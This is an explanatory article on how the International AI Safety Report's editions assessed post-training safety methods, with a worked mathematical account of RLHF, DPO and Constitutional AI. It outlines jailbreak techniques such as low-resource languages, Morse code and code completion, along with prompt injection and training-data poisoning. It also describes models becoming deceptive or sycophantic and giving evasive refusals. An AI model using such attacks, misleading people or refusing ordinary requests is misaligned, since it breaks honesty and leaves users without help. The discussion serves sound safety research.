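# Training more trustworthy models: what the International AI Safety Report found about post-training methods

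## What is the report, and which training methods does it assess?

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of what advanced AI can do, what risks it brings and which techniques reduce them. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Every full edition has a section on how developers train AI models to behave well and how far they can trust the result. Each of these sections reports progress, but none identifies a method that reliably stops a model from doing even plainly harmful things.

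### Origins, editions and authors

The series goes back to November 2023, when the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Thirty nations agreed there to develop an independent, international report on the risks of the most capable AI, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) page. Britain then commissioned Bengio to deliver it and provided a secretariat. Five publications have followed:

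- May 2024: the Interim Report, in full Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which 75 experts produced in about six months for the AI Seoul Summit. The copy on the preprint server arXiv carries a December 2024 date, which can mislead anyone trying to put the editions in order.
- 29 January 2025: the 2025 Report, in full Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first complete edition, with 96 experts, in time for the AI Action Summit in Paris.
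- 15 October 2025: the First Key Update, in which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update*, covered new capabilities and what they imply for risk.
- 25 November 2025: the Second Key Update, in which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update*, turned to technical safeguards and risk management. Of the two updates, this is the one that bears on training.
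- 3 February 2026: the 2026 Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), with more than 100 experts, ahead of the AI Impact Summit in India. It has a narrower scope than its predecessor, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but it keeps the material on training.

The team added the Key Updates because annual reports could not keep up with the field, as it explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article for the news site Transformer. For example, the evidence cutoff for the 2025 Report was 5 December 2024. Before the report came out, OpenAI published test results for a new model, o3, that were strong enough for Bengio to add a note at the front. The 2026 Report draws on work from before December 2025, so its evidence is now a year old.

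An independent team writes the report and has full discretion over its content. For the 2026 Report, the team had over 30 members, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior advisers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, to reviewers from companies and civil society, and to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. The panel gives only technical feedback, so governments choose some of the reviewers but have no veto. Panel members could record disagreements in the Interim Report, and one member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, recorded that he thought its tone was excessively negative.

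Company influence is a more delicate matter because the firms that train the leading models also do much of the research on training them. Bengio kept private-sector representatives out of the Interim Report to avoid conflicts of interest. From 2025 onwards, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers, and OpenAI joined them for 2026. To help readers check for company influence, the reference lists put an asterisk next to any work that a for-profit AI company published, or whose authors mostly work for one. In the 2026 Report, the reference supporting the statement that training on human feedback works has an asterisk, but the one for that method's main drawback does not.

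The International AI Safety Report synthesises published research, some of it not peer reviewed. It contains no new experiments and recommends no policies. Its claims can therefore be only as strong as the studies it cites, which vary a good deal in quality.

### How developers make a language model

The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT. A large language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that represents its strength. Developers train the model on examples instead of writing rules for it, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong.

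Pre-training comes first and usually takes the most computing power. In an example from the 2024 Interim Report, the model receives the first 500 words of a Wikipedia article and has to predict the 501st. Its first predictions are random. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights after errors, and over a huge body of text, mostly from the internet, the predictions become good. Predicting well requires grammar, facts and some grasp of context, so the model acquires general background knowledge. The Interim Report gives PaLM, a Google model trained on 6,144 chips for 50 days, as an example of a large training run. The 2026 report describes runs that use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and last weeks or months. The resulting model is called a "base model".

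Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. Broadly, developers give the base model tasks, mark good responses as positive examples and mistakes as negative ones, and update the weights to make good responses more likely. Then they test the model and repeat the process. Much of this is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. The model may imitate examples of good answers, or developers may use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the algorithm rewards some and penalises others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward depends on what people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead uses a check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Thousands of contracted workers have supplied the human judgements, although developers increasingly use AI-generated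 data as well.

Post-training changes how a model responds to a question. Suppose someone types, "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" A base model may well continue with "And does the same thing work on carpet? I've already tried salt", because one question often leads to another on web forums. After post-training, the model replies that the person should blot the stain and rinse it in cold water before washing the shirt. The base model probably had the same information about stains, but it had learned to continue documents, and an answer is only one possible continuation. If someone asks a base model how to build a weapon, it likewise produces whatever text seems probable, which may be the instructions.

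Pre-training uses trillions of data points, and fine-tuning adds a tiny amount of explicit human guidance by comparison. The Interim Report and the 2025 Report both infer from this that human feedback may be unable to remove all the harmful knowledge a model has picked up from the internet.

### One stage of training, two purposes

The 2026 Report covers post-training methods for safety under the heading "Developing safer models", more than a hundred pages after its opening list of key developments. In that list, "post-training" refers to techniques that have made models more capable, by refining them for specific tasks and by letting them use more computing power while they work out an answer. (The second need not involve any training.) Readers can therefore easily get the impression that post-training has little to do with safety.

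The edition's glossary defines post-training as refining a model's "capabilities and behaviour", and its table of development stages puts RLHF under post-training. Reinforcement learning can improve either one, because it makes a model do more of whatever earns the reward. If the reward goes to correct proofs, the model gets better at mathematics, and if it goes to replies that people judge harmless, the model becomes better behaved. RLHF usually does some of both, since the people rating the replies like useful answers too. So when a company announces that it has put more effort into post-training, nobody can tell from that alone whether the model has become safer.

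### What "safe" and "robust" mean

The 2025 Report distinguishes three properties that people tend to conflate in everyday talk about AI safety. A system behaves *safely* if it avoids harmful mistakes, such as giving out dangerous information or malfunctioning in a way that hurts someone. It is *robust* if it stays safe across many different situations, and *adversarially robust* if it does so even when someone is trying to make it cause harm.

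A model behaves safely if it refuses a plain English request for instructions on making a bomb at home. It is robust if it also refuses when a user happens to ask in Swahili, a language that is scarce in the training data. Researchers have found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in such languages. A model is adversarially robust if it refuses even when a determined user puts the request into Morse code, or hides it in a half-finished computer program and asks the model to complete the code. Such prompts are called jailbreaks, and they are meant to get a model to comply with something it would normally refuse.

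The line between the last two properties depends partly on who is asking. The writers also list Swahili as a jailbreaking technique, because an attacker can choose the language to get around the training. Who is asking also affects what counts as good enough. Most ordinary users will never notice if a model fails on one phrasing in a million, but an attacker who can keep trying needs to find only that one.

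The 2026 Report distinguishes the terms less sharply. Its glossary definition of robustness includes withstanding malicious users, so a claim that models have become "more robust" can mean something different from one edition to the next.

### The methods

The table lists the main methods in the training sections of the three full assessments (2024, 2025 and 2026).

| Method | What developers do | Editions |
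|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | They take harmful material out of the training data before the model learns from it. | 2026 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | They train the model to produce outputs that people rate highly. | All three |
| Scalable oversight | They help people judge AI work that those people could not reliably check alone, often by having an AI point out errors or argue both sides. | All three |
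| Pluralistic alignment | They train the model to take account of people who disagree about how it should act. | 2026 |
| Truthfulness training | They fine-tune the model to answer accurately and to assess its own competence correctly. | 2024, 2025 |
| Adversarial training | They construct inputs that make the model fail, then train it to handle them. | All three |
| Machine unlearning | They train or edit the model so that it loses a particular piece of knowledge or skill. | All three |
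| Editing model internals | They locate the parts of the network behind a behaviour and change those parts directly. | 2024, 2025 |
| Uncertainty about goals | They build in doubt about the objective, so that the system asks people or defers to them when a case is unclear. | 2024 |
| Safe-by-design methods | They try to build systems for which mathematics can guarantee some level of safety. | All three |

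Refusal training (fine-tuning a model to decline harmful requests) has no row because the report covers it together with adversarial training. Unlike the other methods, data filtering can take place before pre-training begins, but it belongs in the list because it shapes what the model itself learns.

These methods are at very different stages of development. RLHF is the main way to fine-tune models to be helpful and harmless, and nearly all leading models go through adversarial training. Mathematical proofs of safety do not yet scale to large models. The 2026 Report notes that nobody outside the companies knows how much they use scalable oversight to train their most advanced systems. Most of the evidence therefore concerns human feedback, training to refuse, and unlearning.

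### Changing the model and guarding it

All the methods in the table change the model, so the resulting safeguards are "baked into the model parameters", as the writers put it. Developers can also add protections around the model without changing it. The report distinguishes between a model and a system. GPT-4o is a model, a set of weights that turns inputs into outputs. ChatGPT is a system that combines such a model with a chat interface, web access, content filters and other software. The 2025 Report has one section on training models and another on monitoring and intervention, which act on the system and leave the model unchanged.

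A model with good safety training declines the bomb request. A filter is separate software that can block the request before the model responds, or block the response before the user sees it. Monitors check for warning signs while the system is running, for example in a user's pattern of requests or in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Other external safeguards include human approval for important decisions and "sandboxing", which limits what an AI agent can access, for instance by stopping it from posting to the internet. The 2026 Report calls these external safeguards a second line of defence and favours using several layers together, because each of them fails some of the time.

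Some research tools can be used either to change a model or to monitor it. If researchers find the internal pattern that accompanies a harmful answer, a developer can edit the model to weaken that pattern, or leave the model unchanged and set up a monitor to flag the pattern when it appears.

The distinction matters most when a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. People who download the weights get the effects of training, which further fine-tuning can undo, but not the filters and monitors that run on the company's own servers. The distinction also matters for interpreting experiments. When a commercial chatbot turns down a request, an outside tester often cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request. A test of the finished product therefore measures both layers together, and if attacks on it become less successful, the cause may be better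 training or just a better filter.

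## What did the successive editions conclude about these methods?

The editions agree more than their headline sentences suggest, because those sentences differ in scope. Bengio's Interim Report and 2025 Report each assess training alone. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) assesses training together with other kinds of risk management. The 2026 Report (Bengio and colleagues) gives one verdict on all technical safeguards, from filtered training data to watermarks.

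| Date | Verdict | What the verdict covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | No approach can ensure that AI systems will be harmless "in all circumstances". | Training |
| January 2025 | No current method can "reliably prevent even overtly unsafe actions". | Training |
| November 2025 | The year brought "tangible progress", but "significant gaps remain". | Risk management, including training |
| February 2026 | Researchers have improved safeguards, but "fundamental limitations remain". | All technical safeguards |

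### Has the verdict changed?

The 2024 sentence means only that safety is not guaranteed, so one dangerous answer in a million would be enough to make it true. The 2025 sentence is much harsher because it is about plainly unsafe behaviour and ordinary reliability. Someone who compared only these two sentences would think the science had gone backwards in eight months.

The core finding is the same in all three full editions. The executive summary of the Interim Report already states that, in real use, the methods had not reliably prevented even overtly harmful outputs. The 2026 Report repeats this judgement in its section on safeguards, which says developers still "cannot fully prevent" well-known harmful actions such as giving instructions for crimes.

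The "fundamental limitations" in the 2026 edition are of two kinds. First, attackers still succeed often, though better training might change this. Second, developers can only partly protect open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, because further fine-tuning can undo the safety training.

Much of the text survives from one edition to the next, so small edits can show where the conclusions changed. The 2024 edition credited adversarial training, in a heading, with making leading systems more robust. The 2025 Report kept the heading but added "though only to a limited extent". It also qualified the claim that unlearning can help to remove dangerous capabilities, adding that unlearning often just suppresses them.

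The 2026 edits, by contrast, are mostly favourable. Both earlier editions rated the effort an attacker needs as "low to moderate", while the 2026 edition says attacks "have become more difficult". The assessment of human feedback has also become less critical. The 2024 edition said that better feedback data was unlikely to be a solution on its own unless developers rethought how they train leading systems. The 2025 edition said it was expected to be part of the solution. The 2026 edition called RLHF an effective way to teach beneficial behaviour, but warned that too much optimisation for approval can make a model deceptive or sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear).

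### Training as one layer among several

The biggest change across the editions is in what they expect training to achieve, and it shows in the growing prominence of layered defences. The Interim Report suggests in its risk management section that several independent layers "may be advisable". The training section of the 2025 Report describes an approach with several prongs as "emerging as necessary". Layering is the first highlight of the Second Key Update and has its own heading in the executive summary of the 2026 Report.

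Layered safeguards are usually pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where harm gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. In the November 2025 version, the first slice is training, followed by filters and other controls on the product, monitoring after release, and society's capacity to absorb whatever still goes wrong.

Suppose that training stops 90% of harmful requests, a filter stops 90% of the remainder, and a monitor stops 90% of what is left after that. One request in a thousand gets through, far fewer than with any one layer alone. But this calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If a request written in code fools both the model and the filter, they count as one layer against that attack, and the true figure is higher. The 2024 edition did specify "independent" layers, but only tests of the whole stack can show how independent a real product's layers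 are.

Events at the companies in 2025 help explain the new emphasis. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models after their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. The companies reported adding protections, and the Second Key Update mentions tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring, all of which work outside the model. A company can therefore make a better case that its product is safe without making the model itself more trustworthy.

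### What lost space

In the 2024 and 2025 editions, the training section had a separate part on truthfulness. It dealt with hallucination, in which a language model makes up facts, biographies or citations. To prevent this, developers can fine-tune the model or let it consult a database as it answers. Other methods try to detect falsehoods rather than prevent them, for instance by checking each claim in an answer separately or by estimating the model's confidence. The International AI Safety Report concluded that these methods could reduce hallucination but not eliminate it.

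The 2026 Report has no row for truthfulness in its table of safeguards. Its chapter on risks now treats fabricated information as a reliability problem, and the Report also lists hallucinated outputs among the problems that safeguards around the finished product can mitigate. It judges that current techniques do not reduce failure rates to the level that many high-stakes uses require.

The 2025 Report gave safe-by-design methods their fullest treatment. They usually combine three elements. A specification sets out which outcomes people want and which they rule out. A world model, which captures cause and effect at least approximately, predicts the outcome of each possible action. A verifier then checks the prediction against the specification and blocks the action if they conflict. If such a system ran a reservoir, the specification might forbid flooding the town downstream. The world model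 would estimate the river's height at each gate setting, and the verifier would reject any setting that took the river over its banks. Nobody had demonstrated a practically useful safety guarantee of this kind for general-purpose AI.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report presented mathematical guarantees as promising because they might hold even outside the conditions in which developers had trained and tested the AI. The 2026 edition is less favorable, saying that the proofs assume test conditions match those of real use. It discusses these guarantees in a short passage that also covers interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings.

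Both statements are defensible. A proof holds wherever its assumptions hold, and a crucial assumption in this design is that the world model is accurate. If the reservoir's model of the river is good, the guarantee covers a storm that nobody tested, but it is worth little if the model leaves out a blocked culvert. However, the writers do not discuss the change. They add that many types of attack have not been tried against such proofs.

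The meaning of "safe-by-design" has also changed. The Second Key Update lists RLHF alongside "other safe-by-design methods", although RLHF offers no guarantees.

### What gained space

The training sections of the 2024 and 2025 editions don't mention data filtering. They treat the contents of the training data mainly as a problem that fine-tuning may be unable to fix. The Second Key Update lists filtering first among the training methods, and the 2026 edition puts it at the top of its table of safeguards. Experiments had suggested that filtering works against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, but less well against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. The International AI Safety Report also describes a commercial obstacle. The coding skill that customers pay for is useful in cyberattacks too, so a developer that limits the danger may make its product less useful.

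The 2024 edition also discussed disagreement among people, but in its section on fairness, where it said that no AI can represent the values of everyone in a diverse society. The 2026 Report treats this disagreement as a problem for training. It gives the example of a user whose family disagrees about euthanasia for a terminally ill, comatose uncle, and who asks the model how to weigh in. Doctors, priests and relatives would rate the possible replies differently, so the model has no single correct rating to learn from.

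Developers can respond in a few ways, each with drawbacks. They can train the model to refuse such questions, which leaves the user without help. They can align it with the median view in a sample of people, but the result then depends heavily on who is sampled. Or they can adapt the model to each user, at the risk of confirming whatever that user already believed. Some researchers object to any technical method of balancing opinions because they think it distracts from who holds wealth and influence. More careful raters or better tools might fix the other weaknesses of human feedback, but this one would remain even if every rater were careful, honest and well informed.

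### Where the editions contradict themselves

The 2025 edition says in the key points at the head of its training section that better knowledge of models' internals had advanced both attack and defence "without a clear winner". But a little further on, it discusses the same research and concludes that "the advantage remains with attackers".

The later passage is more trustworthy because it gives reasons. Defenders had used the concepts that networks represent internally to make image and language models harder to attack, but these defences were not fully robust. Another study had found that language models represent the refusal of harmful requests in a simple way, which makes refusal easy to exploit. The writers saw some hope for models whose weights stay private, because if both attackers and defenders come to depend on knowledge of a model's internals, attackers who cannot inspect them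 are at a disadvantage.

The 2025 Report's summaries also differ on human feedback, and the shorter one is more alarming. According to the key points, growing evidence suggests that current training methods "cause" models to mislead people on difficult questions. The executive summary says they "may" encourage it. "May" is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports, since the body text describes one study of AI systems answering especially hard questions and others in simulated environments.

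In 2026 the summary is again milder than the section on safeguards. The summary describes attacks as more difficult and says that users can "sometimes" still obtain harmful outputs. The section on safeguards says that attackers "still succeed at a high rate" and that progress on worst-case robustness (how a model behaves under the most effective attacks) "has been slow". These statements are compatible, but a minister who reads only the summary will be more reassured than one who reads both. Seoighe complained in 2024 that the tone was too negative, but on attacks, at least, the tone of the later summaries is too positive.

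The Second Key Update has a weaker argument than either. It reports that attack success rates are falling, and then that getting round safeguards may be becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. For the second claim, it cites research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts. That is good evidence that one kind of attack is cheap, but showing that attacks are becoming cheaper relative to defences would require measuring the costs of both at two different dates.

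The editions also differ on whether developers have used scalable oversight. The 2025 edition stated that developers had not used AI-assisted methods of scalable oversight to train general-purpose AI, whereas the 2026 edition called the extent of its use "not publicly known". The newer wording covers a wider range of methods, which may explain part of the difference, but it is still the safer statement.

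### How strong is the evidence?

In a note at the end of the Interim Report, Bengio wrote that the next edition should sometimes be more explicit about how compelling a study is, given its methodology. The first two editions list six signs of a high-quality source, including a clear description of methods, open discussion of limitations and influence in the field. These signs help to decide which studies to include, but not how much weight a reader should give each one.

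The 2025 Report is specific in places about how well a method worked. It notes, for example, that training an AI to debate itself had helped human judges only on a simple reading comprehension task, with mixed results on other tasks such as mathematics. The 2026 table of safeguards is less informative. It lists some praise and some doubt for every method, so adversarial training, which nearly all leading models go through, looks about as well established as mathematical verification, which hardly any product uses.

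The asterisk for industry work has changed meaning between editions. In 2024 and 2025 it applied to company publications and to preprints with at least half their authors at AI companies. An article from a scientific conference could go unmarked. OpenAI's 2022 paper "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", a central source for RLHF, has no asterisk in either edition. The 2025 list also applies the rule inconsistently. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models has no asterisk, while a document from the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, has one. The 2026 definition covers any paper with more than half its authors at AI companies. Counting asterisks across editions would therefore be misleading.

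In the 2026 Report's table, the six rows on developing safer models cite 19 different works, only two of which have an asterisk. Six of the eight works cited on content filters and on monitors that read a model's written reasoning have one, as do all three references for the statement that developers increasingly study and deploy layered systems. So the evidence on changing the model comes mostly from outside the companies, while the evidence on the layers that have become much more prominent since 2024 relies heavily on the companies' own research.

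An asterisk does not prove that a work is biased. One of the two marked works on safer models is a crowd-sourced collection of more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, which is unfavorable evidence about those models. Companies also have access to models and usage data that academics lack.

The 2026 edition's main evidence of progress is a chart of success rates for "prompt injection" attacks, which are inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards. The figures are "as reported by AI developers" and come from a document that Anthropic published about its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The chart compares that model with rivals from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, so one of the competitors supplied the comparison. This is less worrying than it sounds because the underlying data come from the crowd-sourced study, but the claim that safeguards are improving still needs a source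 without a competing model. The description of the success rates also became less cautious, changing from "falling slightly" in November 2025 to "falling" in February 2026.

The optimism about data filtering is based on very few experiments. The 2026 Report cites the same study for the claim that filtering helps open-weight models resist tampering, for the claim that it works best on broad fields of knowledge, and again in the section on open-weight models. Other findings have gained support over time. The Report cited one work in 2024, one in 2025 and four in 2026 for the claim that chatbots behave worse in languages that are scarce in their training data. For sycophancy, it cited one, two and four. Readers can trust these two findings more than most of the others.

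Some of the evidence comes from systems unlike the ones people use. The 2024 edition warned that adversarial training can make a model worse at its normal work, based on research on image models. (It had separate evidence that such training can weaken language models against attacks the training didn't cover.) The 2025 training section omits the warning, and the 2026 edition keeps only a general remark about safeguards and usefulness. The model replies in the tables of jailbreaks were made up as illustrations, and the International AI Safety Report notes that leading models now resist most of the techniques shown. The tables therefore explain how an attack works but don't predict what a current model will do.

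The largest gap in the evidence concerns real-world use. According to the Second Key Update, developers release models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or to collect systematic data on how well they work. Companies also vary widely in how much they disclose. Most of the evidence on attacks therefore shows whether a determined tester can make a model misbehave, but not how often anyone does so to cause harm, which the 2025 Report called unclear.

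## How does training on human feedback work?

RLHF converts people's choices between answers into numerical scores, then trains a model to produce answers that score highly. Researchers developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, and later used it to train models to summarise text. In 2022 OpenAI extended it to requests of almost any kind with the InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes each step in detail, so InstructGPT is a good example of how the method works, although developers have changed it since.

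### Demonstrations and comparisons

OpenAI began with a base model, GPT-3. The company hired about 40 contractors through a screening test that checked, among other things, how well they spotted potentially harmful outputs. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some they made up themselves. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

Imitation has a practical limit, because somebody has to write every example. Comparing answers is often easier. Many people can tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either. So in the second step the model produced between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs to compare, and a ranking of nine gives 36. OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

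### Turning comparisons into scores

The third step is to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Nobody tells it what the right number is, since the contractors only ranked the answers. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for contests between pairs. (The Elo ratings of chess players rest on the same idea.) If answer A has reward r(A) and answer B has reward r(B), then

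P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If the rewards for two answers are 1.2 and 0.2, then exp(1.2) is 3.32 and exp(0.2) is 1.22, so the chance that a person prefers the first answer is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22), or 73%. Equal rewards would make it 50%, and a gap of 2 would make it 88%. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 also give 73%. OpenAI therefore had to choose a zero point, and did so by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

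Developers train the reward model by penalising it more heavily when it gave a lower probability to the answer the person chose. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example, it is 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if the person chose the second. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the average penalty as small as possible, which raises the scores of popular answers and lowers those of unpopular ones.

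The reward model's score predicts what people would choose, so it reproduces any systematic error in their choices. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models correctly predicted the choices of the contractors whose judgments they were trained on only 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. But the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so much of the error probably reflects disagreement among people.

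### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

In the fourth step, OpenAI gave the model about 31,000 customer prompts without human labels. The model wrote an answer to each, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. One reason for using reinforcement learning is that text consists of separate words, so the algorithm can't adjust a finished answer slightly towards a higher score, as it could with a continuous quantity. It has to try whole answers and reinforce the better ones.

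If the reward were the only goal, the model could drift a long way from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons to prevent this. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and an unrestrained model may settle on a single high-scoring answer and lose its variety. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting, and train the model to maximise

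average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Here, it is the logarithm of an answer's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the answers the new model might give. If nothing has changed, the result is zero. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this difference, so a high β keeps the model close to its starting point, while a low β lets it change more to increase its reward.

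This problem has an exact solution. For each possible answer y to a given prompt,

new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 100%. In words, training multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales.

Suppose the model has only two possible replies to the question about a red wine stain. The good one, to blot the stain and rinse it in cold water, starts at 10%. The bad one, to scrub it with hot water, starts at 90%. The good reply has a reward of 2, the bad one has 0, and β is 0.5. The good reply's probability is multiplied by exp(2/0.5), which is about 54.6, giving 5.46. The bad reply's probability is multiplied by exp(0), which is 1, so it stays at 0.9. Rescaling the two numbers to add up to 1 gives the good reply 5.46 / 6.36, or about 86%, and the bad one about 14%.

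It may seem odd that the best result leaves so many bad replies in place. The table shows why the calculation stops there.

| Share of good replies | Average reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 86% (the solution) | 1.72 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.15 | 0.85 |

Raising the good reply's probability from 86% to 100% would increase the reward slightly but increase the penalty more. With β at 2, the good reply's probability would reach only 23%. With β at 0.1, the bad reply's probability would fall to about one in 54 million.

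In this ideal solution, no output that was possible before training becomes impossible, however low its reward, because the exponential of any finite number is greater than zero. Training can make an answer as rare as the developer likes but cannot remove it entirely, which is one reason to doubt that such training erases dangerous knowledge. An answer that starts with a probability of exactly zero would also stay at zero, whatever its reward, so RLHF in this idealised form only redistributes probability among outputs the model could already produce.

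Real training only approximates the formula. Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer, and PPO works from a limited sample. OpenAI also changed the objective for the final InstructGPT models, adding ordinary text prediction to the reinforcement learning because RLHF had made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. This greatly reduced the drop in test performance, and the contractors did not like the answers any less.

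### How well did it work?

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples to follow, so good prompting could recover some, but not most, of the benefit. In tasks where the answer should have used only information in the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

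OpenAI also hired a second group of contractors who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first group. The first group's preference is therefore unlikely to be explained by contractors simply liking the habits they had taught the model, although both groups came through the same suppliers and more than 96% of the training data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues described the result as alignment with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with human values in general.

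The 2026 Report judges RLHF an effective way to teach beneficial behaviour. The InstructGPT results strongly support this for following instructions, but much less for avoiding harm. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, and did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias. This is unsurprising, since OpenAI prioritised helpfulness during training, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. It asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

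### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF is cumbersome because a developer has to train a reward model, then repeatedly run a large language model to produce new answers for the reward model to score. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips both stages.

Their method uses the exact solution in reverse. If training multiplies an answer's probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales, then the change in probability reveals the reward:

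r(y) = β × log(new probability of y / old probability of y) + β × log Z

Z is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. It cancels out because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. In the stain example, the good reply's probability rose by a factor of 8.6 (logarithm 2.15), and the bad reply's fell to 0.157 of its old value (logarithm −1.85). The difference between the logarithms is 4, and multiplying it by β (0.5) recovers the original reward gap of 2.

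A developer can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train it directly on the human comparisons. At the start, the model is identical to the reference copy, so the formula gives a reward gap of zero and each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. Each training step raises the probability of the answer that people preferred relative to the one they rejected. The step is larger when the model has the order badly wrong. Without this weighting, training could make the model's output degenerate.

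In experiments on models with up to 6 billion weights, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF with PPO. It matched or beat existing methods at writing summaries and single replies in a dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

DPO still needs good comparisons, and it typically learns from a fixed set of them. In RLHF, the reward model can score new answers that the language model starts to give during training, but in DPO nobody has compared those answers, so the data contains no direct information about them. DPO can also differ from the ideal solution in a subtler way when people always choose the same answer from a pair. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, so the probability of the rejected answer can approach zero without ever reaching it.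 How far it falls depends on when the developer stops training.

### AI feedback and written principles

Human labels are slow to collect, and even if a company published tens of thousands of them, nobody could read them all and say what the model had learned to value. Anthropic tried replacing many of the labels with a short list of written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used about ten principles, which they said they had chosen in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes.

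Their method has two stages. In the first, a model that RLHF has already made helpful, but not harmless, answers a harmful request. For example, when asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to criticise its reply, and it answers that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the reply, it advises against the idea. The researchers can repeat the criticism and rewriting several times, drawing a principle at random for each round, and then fine-tune a pre-trained model on the final versions.

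The second stage resembles ordinary RLHF, except that an AI makes the comparisons about harm. The model from the first stage writes two answers to a harmful prompt, and another model answers a multiple-choice question about which one better fits a given principle. These choices, together with human comparisons about helpfulness, are used to train a reward model, which then guides reinforcement learning as in ordinary RLHF. People wrote the principles and supplied all the labels for helpfulness, but they did not label any outputs as harmful.

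Crowdworkers who compared the models' answers judged the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human feedback. The new models were also less evasive and explained their objections to harmful requests. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to such requests, and the model could get stuck giving them for the rest of a conversation.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to human feedback. The crowdworkers who judged the models had new instructions to prefer the less evasive answer when two were equally harmless. The older models had learned from people without those instructions, which may explain part of the gap. The experiment does show convincingly that AI labels can replace human ones for judging harm, but it doesn't settle whether they should. Written principles are easier to inspect than a large set of labels, but the model still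 has to interpret them, and Bai and colleagues acknowledged that automating more of the supervision could obscure how decisions are made.

### Reasoning about a written specification

In Constitutional AI, the principles shape the training labels, but the final model never has to learn the principles. It has to infer the rules from which answers were preferred. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the model the text of its principles. The method relies on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

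OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It gives this model a prompt and the relevant part of its safety policy, and the model reasons about the policy before answering. A reward model, which also has access to the policy, then filters the results. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so the model has to learn to recall the rules. In the last stage, OpenAI uses the same reward model in reinforcement learning to reward answers that comply with the policy. People write the policy, but they don't need to write or label the answers.

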